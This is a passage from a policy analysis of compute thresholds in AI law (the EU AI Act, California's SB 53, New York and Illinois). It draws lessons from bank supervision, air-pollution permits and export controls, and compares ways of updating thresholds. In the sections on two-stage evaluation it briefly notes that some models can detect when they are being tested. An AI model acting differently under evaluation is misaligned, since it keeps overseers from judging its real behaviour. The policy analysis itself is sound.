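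Part of this disagreement is about different periods. Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, when the bank was already above $100 billion and had its larger team. The higher threshold can explain why SVB had no such team in 2019, but not why the team later hesitated for a year. The Fed's inspector general took roughly this position in a separate report. The law firm Davis Polk reads that report as attributing weaker supervision to the looser rules only while SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

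There is therefore good evidence that the higher threshold delayed close supervision, but only weak evidence that it caused the later hesitation. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary version as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. No review can show that a larger team in 2019 would have saved the bank. Barr acknowledged in his review how hard it is to separate the causes of a single failure.

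SVB's growth also showed that rules tied to a fixed threshold can take effect long after a firm crosses it. Its average assets passed $100 billion in June 2021, but because of long transition periods, some of the most important rules had still not taken effect when it failed 21 months later. The American AI laws have a similar but shorter delay, because a developer whose revenue passes $500 million does not count as large until the following January.

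### Air-pollution permits and carbon dioxide

Congress set the Clean Air Act's permit thresholds in the 1970s and in 1990 with ordinary pollutants in mind. In areas that meet air-quality standards, a company needs a permit to build a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of any air pollutant, or 100 tons for certain industries. It generally needs a separate permit to operate a plant that could emit 100 tons a year.

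These figures work for pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, which only large plants emit in such amounts. Carbon dioxide is different, because heating a big office building can produce hundreds of tons a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2010 that its new greenhouse gas rules for vehicles also brought these gases into the permit system, and estimated what would happen if it used the statutory numbers:

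| | Before | With greenhouse gases at the statutory numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications for building permits each year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $12 million | More than $1.5 billion |
| Sites needing operating permits | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost of administering them | $62 million | $21 billion |

The EPA therefore substituted its own threshold. A plant would need a permit because of its greenhouse gases only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, 400 to 1,000 times the thresholds in the statute.

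In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the EPA's change to the statutory thresholds. Justice Scalia wrote for a 5 to 4 majority that an agency has "no power to 'tailor' legislation to bureaucratic policy goals". He reasoned that if the statutory numbers gave absurd results for greenhouse gases, the EPA should have concluded that these gases did not trigger the permit requirements at all. The Court also ruled, 7 to 2, that the EPA could require greenhouse gas controls at plants that needed a building permit anyway because of other pollutants.

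The practical loss was small. By the EPA's figures, the plants that needed permits anyway produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from American stationary sources, and its 100,000-ton threshold would have covered 86%. The older trigger happened to cover most of the right plants because plants that burn a lot of fuel emit both greenhouse gases and the pollutants that the older trigger was based on.

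AI lawmakers can't count on that kind of luck. If the threshold in California's SB 53 came to cover hundreds of unremarkable models, the Attorney General could decline to sue their developers but could not change the threshold or exempt them. Developers who ignored the law would still be breaking it, and the next Attorney General might enforce it. The European Commission could respond more easily because the AI Act lets it amend its threshold.

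### Staying just below the line

Nvidia knew the limit, so it redesigned its chips to comply with it. Banks do something similar by postponing growth. Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) cites banks' estimates that crossing $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and its sources believe that mid-sized banks have been delaying mergers to stay below the thresholds. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in a decade. This suggests that the thresholds discourage mergers, but high interest rates and antitrust review do too, so the count does not show how many mergers the thresholds prevented.

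The Fed is now working on raising the $700 billion threshold to about $1 trillion, and the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to about $150 billion. In a speech on 6 October, summarised in Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), Bowman argued that a fixed dollar figure gradually stops reflecting the judgement behind it. Economic growth and inflation make an unchanged threshold stricter each year. She also questioned the $10 billion threshold for community banks, because a bank that grows past it may still be running the same simple business.

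French data give a better measurement of how companies respond. A French firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and meet many other requirements that don't apply at 49. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms, and that the economy lost about 3.4% of GDP in total. Most of that loss came from productive firms staying too small and from wages that did not adjust.

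Askenazy, Breda and colleagues later compared the firms' own staff reports with payroll records, and found a much smaller pile-up at 49 in the payroll records. Many of the firms had apparently understated their staff instead of refusing to grow. If so, the economic loss is smaller than the first study suggests, and the remedy is to check staff numbers more carefully, whereas firms that really stop hiring will respond only to a smaller jump in duties at the threshold.

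The same question would arise if many AI developers reported 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Some might have stopped training early, and others might have left part of the training out of the count. Outside estimates of training compute are currently too rough to reveal such a cluster. The Commission could look for one if it collected compute figures from developers just below 10^25 FLOP as well as above it.

### What the fixed numbers did well

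In each of these fields, a company could usually find out easily whether the law covered it. An exporter could rate a computer from its specifications and a bank could read its balance sheet, whereas the Commission took 224 days to decide whether Edge was an important gateway. Coverage is harder to determine when lawmakers use several numbers. SVB and its supervisors spent considerable effort, and SVB hired consultants, to work out which of the Fed's categories and transition periods applied.

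Companies also knew whether a rule would apply to them before they spent money. Nvidia could design the H20 knowing that the chip would not need a licence, at least until the government demanded one by letter. The same certainty made the redesigns possible, since a company that knows exactly where the threshold is can always build something just below it. Lawmakers can make the threshold harder to game only by measuring something more closely tied to the danger.

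Fixed numbers also treat companies alike, and they work even when officials are timid. SVB's supervisors had 31 open findings against it when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, but they had to gather more evidence and get colleagues to agree before each tougher step. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement to make SVB fix its management, and the bank collapsed before they delivered it. The old liquidity rule would have put SVB in breach as early as March 2022, when its ratio was 99.3% against a minimum of 100%, and nobody would have had to judge whether the bank was well run.

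## How can a threshold keep up with the technology?

Suppose a legislature wants to cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. The largest run uses 10^27 FLOP, so the legislature sets the line at 10^26. If the largest run then grows fourfold a year, the line stands at one-fortieth of it after one year and one-hundred-sixtieth after two:

10^26 / (4 × 10^27) = 1/40

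10^26 / (16 × 10^27) = 1/160

To keep its original meaning, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in two years. A legislature worried about a particular ability, such as help with biological weapons, would have to lower it instead. If better methods cut the compute needed for that ability threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. The right thresholds for the two purposes would then differ by a factor of 144, so whoever updates the threshold has to decide first what it is for.

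Erben and colleagues would use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability becomes harder as training methods improve. They give two other reasons for raising a threshold over time. Society may learn to defend itself against a capability that was once dangerous, and a regulator can assess only so many models.

### The argument over the EU's 10^25

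In a compromise paper from the AI Act negotiations, the Council of the EU (2023) proposed two quantitative thresholds for the initial classification of systemic-risk models. The final Article 51 has only one, the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls such one-dimensional thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should apply equally whatever technique a company uses. A rule built around one technique also goes out of date when that technique changes, so it needs more upkeep.

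Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to keep the threshold up to date, and gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build dangerous models on weaker hardware, but cheaper computing can be a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models then exceed it.

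The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, it must first consult experts from each member state. After it adopts an amendment, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, though that would not undo amendments already in force. The procedure is quick by legislative standards, but if the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a threshold set at one-tenth of its size would equal about one-fourteenth after three months and one-twentieth after six.

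Pressure to use this power grew in 2025. In February, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described how efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the compute threshold. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that in July, independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the code of practice urged the Commission to raise the threshold.

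France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on their own companies. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on AI safety, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already had one in Article 52, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or broader procedure. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, so the Digital Omnibus left Article 51 unchanged.

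An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. In September, Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel told Taiwan's Central News Agency that hundreds would do so within a few years, and that nobody knew how the Commission would supervise them all. United Daily News also reported his complaint that what worked six months ago may no longer apply today.

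Arab48 reported in October that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had defended the law's ability to keep pace. She cited the scientific panel's advice and the fact that the rules cover a model's whole life. As of early December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have announced a replacement.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would match the threshold used by the American states and exempt most of the older models. It would also shift the burden of proof from developers to the Commission. The developer of a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP must now persuade the Commission that the model is an exception, whereas under the higher threshold the Commission would have to find the model and justify designating it. This tradeoff is acceptable if nearly all the models between the two thresholds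 are ordinary and the Commission is able to look for the few that are not. The French and German argument about burdens on local firms does not address either condition.

### Who can change the American numbers

California's SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, which Maldonado contrasts with the Commission's power to amend the EU threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other things, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which doesn't have to act on them. Even if it acts at once on the first report, the resulting bill might take effect in January 2028, by which time the largest training run would have grown another fourfold.

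New York and Illinois wrote 10^26 into their statutes, so changing the figure there also requires a legislative vote. New York's new office can consider further reporting requirements, and outside auditors will examine large developers in Illinois every year. Both should produce evidence about whether the threshold still covers the right models, though neither can change it. South Korea's government can change its figure more easily because it is in an enforcement decree.

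A developer now calculates one total and compares it with one number, which would no longer be enough if the three states updated their thresholds to different numbers. If California moved to 4 × 10^26 and the other two did not, a model at 2 × 10^26 would be a frontier model in New York and Illinois but not in California. Maldonado expects legal definitions to diverge over time, and wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works with developers on testing, to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it up to date.

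Before California passed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by Governor Newsom, recommended that lawmakers provide ways to revise or replace both the metric and its value. The law's annual review of definitions allows for this, since the department could recommend a metric other than compute. But a legislature that finds it hard to update a number every year will find it even harder to adopt a new metric.

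### Reviews on a schedule

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it doubles between reviews. A regulator that wanted the threshold to average one-tenth of the largest run would therefore set it slightly above one-tenth at each review and let it fall slightly below before the next. With a review every three years, the largest run would grow 64-fold between reviews.

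At each review, the regulator would consider how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much more efficient training has become. If evaluations keep showing that covered models pose little risk, the regulator should raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models again. They say it might need an extra condition, such as a development date, to exclude those models.

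Regular reviews reduce false positives and give officials a set occasion to look for false negatives. They also give developers dates to plan around. A developer that expects the threshold to rise from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 on 1 July might postpone a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 by a few weeks to avoid the duties. It might also choose what to disclose before a review in the hope of influencing the result.

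Large training runs typically take two to six months, so if the threshold is reviewed twice a year, a six-month run will always overlap with a review. The simplest way to protect developers from a change mid-run is to apply the threshold in force when the main run begins. Erben and colleagues also propose that the regulator publish a non-binding range for future thresholds, based on the growth of training compute, so that developers know roughly what to expect. They would allow emergency changes in extraordinary circumstances, so the protection would be incomplete.

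### Continuous review by experts

A permanent expert body could watch the technology all year and propose a change whenever the evidence justified one. Erben and colleagues lean towards this option in their detailed analysis because people who follow training methods every week are more likely to notice a trend than a committee that meets occasionally. Their summary recommends twice-yearly reviews, but the two approaches are compatible if the same body does both, with the scheduled reviews as a minimum.

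This approach does the most to reduce false negatives caused by sudden breakthroughs. It is less predictable, and it relies on experts whose main source of information may be the companies they regulate. A developer could show the body a powerful model it did not intend to release, in order to get the threshold changed in a way that hurt the developer's competitors. A minimum period between ordinary changes would limit the disruption.

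The EU already has some of the necessary institutions in its 60-member scientific panel and the AI Office, but staffing is the weak point. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit evaluating models had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy, the Omnibus added a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still depends on the yearly budget.

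### Lines that move by formula

A legislature can write the adjustment into the law, so that it avoids repeated decisions and nobody has to lobby for each increase. The statute could turn the example that opened this section into a rule by defining a covered model as one trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Erben and colleagues give this threshold as their example of a dynamic one. Under Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would keep the number of covered models roughly stable.

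A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run makes one company's duties depend on another company's announcements. Suppose the leading developer discloses a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and the developer's own older model at 3 × 10^26 falls outside the law, along with competitors' models of that size. A developer that preferred to keep its competitors covered could stay silent. Since outside estimates of compute are often wrong by a factor of two, the threshold would be uncertain by the same factor unless developers had to report their totals.

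Erben and colleagues suggest using the general growth trend of leading models, which is harder to manipulate than a single run. A median would also be harder to manipulate. If the four largest genuine runs are all 10^27 FLOP and a fifth company falsely claims 10^28, the average rises to 2.8 × 10^27 but the median stays at 10^27. If the regulator calculated the figure once a year and announced it six months before it took effect, developers would have time to plan.

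A still simpler formula raises the threshold by a fixed factor every January. Everyone can calculate the threshold years ahead, but the factor depends on a forecast that may be wrong. If the threshold starts at one-tenth of the largest training run and quadruples every year while the largest run only doubles, the threshold overtakes the largest run after about 3.3 years and the law covers no new runs.

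None of these formulas suits a law aimed at a specific danger, because the threshold in such a law should fall as training improves. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are aimed at specific dangers, so a relative threshold would suit them poorly unless they also had some way to cover smaller models.

The United States briefly adopted a moving threshold for export controls. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The exemption would have covered more powerful models as open-weight models improved. The rationale was that restricting a model achieves little when foreign buyers can download a better one, which was also the main argument for raising the old limits on computer exports. The Trump administration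 rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

Legislators would have less reason to copy that exemption into a safety law. An export rule is meant to keep a technology from particular countries, so it fails once the technology is freely available there. A safety law requires developers to test their models, secure them and report incidents, and those duties can still prevent harm when a similar model is available elsewhere.

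### Adding revenue or research spending

California, New York and Illinois reduce the problems caused by an outdated compute threshold by reserving most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue threshold goes out of date far more slowly. At 3% inflation, it loses about 14% of its real value in five years, while fourfold annual growth would multiply the compute used in the largest training run about a thousandfold over the same period. Hundreds of models may pass 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but far fewer companies will have made them.

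The drawback is more false negatives, because a company's sales have little to do with what its model can do. A laboratory that raises $3 billion from investors and sells nothing is a small developer under these laws, even if it trains the most capable model in the world. Lawmakers could cover such a laboratory by applying the law to any developer that passes 10^26 FLOP and either has $500 million in revenue or spends that much a year on AI research.

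Research spending is harder to audit than revenue. Companies would have to separate AI research from other engineering and decide how to value computing credits that an investor supplied instead of cash. Companies spending just below the threshold would have a reason to call some of their research product development. Tax authorities deal with similar questions when they grant research credits, so the task is feasible, but an attorney general's office would need accountants to do it.

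### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan went further in 2025 and argued that frontier AI regulation should apply to companies instead of models. Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* quotes their view that regulating models and their uses may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier development. They also point out that American law has regulated corporate entities for centuries, often successfully.

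A company-level trigger avoids several of the problems that make compute thresholds outdated. The duties would cover a laboratory's small experimental models, its reinforcement learning, the agents it runs for its own staff and the computation it uses to answer questions, regardless of how much compute was used to train any one model. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a regulator supervising OpenAI as a company would not first have had to establish that the Act covers unreleased models or that the model involved had exceeded a compute threshold.

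The state laws already do this in part, since the frameworks and audits they require apply to large frontier developers. But a company counts as one only if it trains, or plans to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that could reach dangerous capabilities with less compute would have none of these duties, however much it spent.

Bommasani and colleagues consider generic developer-level thresholds currently undesirable. A company's size is a poor guide to the models it builds. A bank might spend billions on software and train only modest fraud detectors, while a small laboratory might build a dangerous model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, an eighth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, yet V3 scored higher on Hobbhahn and colleagues' measure. But a single training run is only part of a research budget, so a test based on total spending would miss fewer laboratories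 like DeepSeek than a test based on the cost of one run.

The objection is strong against a trigger based on size alone, but weaker against one that combines large research spending with work on general-purpose models. Even with the combined trigger, the regulator would need supervisors who know each company well and are willing to act, which the Federal Reserve lacked at Silicon Valley Bank. It would also need a separate rule for small companies that modify powerful open-weight models.

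### A filter followed by an evaluation

An outdated threshold does less harm if crossing it leads only to a check that takes little effort, as in the two-stage system described earlier. The regulator can keep the first threshold low to catch efficient models, and can update its tests without asking a legislature to change the threshold. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* makes the related point that the EU's code should evolve as methods for identifying the models that need scrutiny change.

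A fixed initial threshold shifts work to the regulator. For example, a unit of 36 people who each work 44 weeks a year has 1,584 staff-weeks. If 200 models a year cross the threshold and each check takes 4 staff-weeks, the checks take 800. Full evaluations of the 20 most worrying models, at 40 staff-weeks each, take another 800. The total of 1,600 slightly exceeds the unit's capacity before it has investigated any incidents or considered any rebuttals. The staff-weeks per model are invented, but the total grows every year as more models cross the fixed threshold.

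Developers could do the checks themselves, as they do under most company frameworks. This would save the regulator time and give the companies more control over the result. The second stage also has all the weaknesses of capability testing, including that some models can detect when they are being tested.

### A presumption open in both directions

In the EU, providers can rebut the presumption for models above the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate models below it. In principle, this corrects for models the threshold wrongly includes or misses, without changing the threshold itself. Erben and colleagues note that the compute classification need not be perfect, because the Commission can still designate models that fall below the threshold.

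The two corrections do not work equally well. Developers of models above the threshold submit evidence themselves, but nobody has to notify the Commission about models below it, so the Commission depends on alerts from the scientific panel, public benchmarks and whatever its own staff notice. It could learn of more such models by requiring a one-page notice, with no other duties attached, from developers close to the threshold, for instance above a third of it.

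Designation also needs up-to-date criteria. Article 52 lets the European Commission specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act. But according to LexisNexis, the internal note that made the threshold review a priority for 2026 listed systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 while postponing that work, it would rely more heavily on designation under vague criteria.

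Unlike the other designs, a two-way presumption produces exceptions that show when the threshold is wrong. If the Commission accepted 15 of 20 rebuttals in a year, the threshold would be too low. If it designated ten models below the threshold and most turned out to be dangerous, the threshold would be too high, or compute would be the wrong measure. This works only if developers with good cases file rebuttals and the Commission publishes at least the totals.

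### The case for leaving the number alone

Opponents of frequent revision argue that it takes away the main advantage of a rule, which is that people can rely on it. Developers choose a model's size and reserve chips months ahead, and investors want to know what duties will follow. Mario Mariniello, Martens's colleague at Bruegel, told the same news agency that uncertainty, including about compliance standards, is a far more serious problem for companies than regulation itself. Frequent revision would also give companies and governments regular opportunities to lobby. France and Germany have asked for a higher threshold once, and under twice-yearly reviews they could ask every six months.

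The head of the European Commission's AI regulation and compliance team defended swift revisions of the EU's AI law because the technology moves fast, but acknowledged the need for legal certainty and predictability (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU AI law revisions justified by fast-paced technology, Commission official says*).

The argument is strongest against sudden changes and against lowering the threshold, which can impose duties on a developer that has already committed its money. Raising the threshold seldom upsets anyone's plans, though it may exempt a dangerous model. This suggests using a different procedure for each. Before raising the threshold, the regulator should have to show that the models it would exempt are harmless, a step the American government largely skipped when it kept raising its computer limits. Before lowering it, the regulator should give notice and exempt training runs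 already under way, unless there is an emergency.

A fixed threshold can be unpredictable too. Once it covers hundreds of ordinary models, officials cannot enforce it against all of them, and a developer has to guess whether they will enforce it against its own. A threshold that changes once a year by a published formula may be easier to plan around than a fixed one that everybody expects the authorities to change or ignore.

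### The options compared

| Approach | Failure it reduces | Failure it worsens | What the regulator needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line left unchanged | Sudden changes and repeated lobbying | False positives as compute grows; false negatives as training improves | Almost nothing at first, then more staff each year |
| Scheduled review | False positives from an outdated line | Timing of training runs to suit the calendar | Power to change the number, compute reports and test results |
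| Continuous expert review | False negatives after a sudden breakthrough | Unpredictability; influence through selective disclosure | Permanent technical staff |
| Line tied to the largest runs | Growth in the number of covered models | False negatives among small, efficient models | Verified compute totals from leading developers |
| Fixed yearly increase | Uncertainty about future lines | Either kind of error if the growth forecast is wrong | A good forecast and a power to correct it |
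| Compute plus revenue or research spending | Burden on small companies | False negatives at small companies | Accounts, and for spending, auditors |
| Regulation of developers | Gaps for internal models and for work after pre-training | False positives at large companies doing ordinary work; false negatives at small ones | Supervisors who know each company |
| Compute filter, then evaluation | Full duties for harmless models | Reliance on tests that models may recognise | Evaluators whose number grows with the models |
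| Rebuttal above, designation below | Both kinds of error in individual cases | Unpredictability below the line; disputes above it | Staff to judge rebuttals, and information about models below the line |
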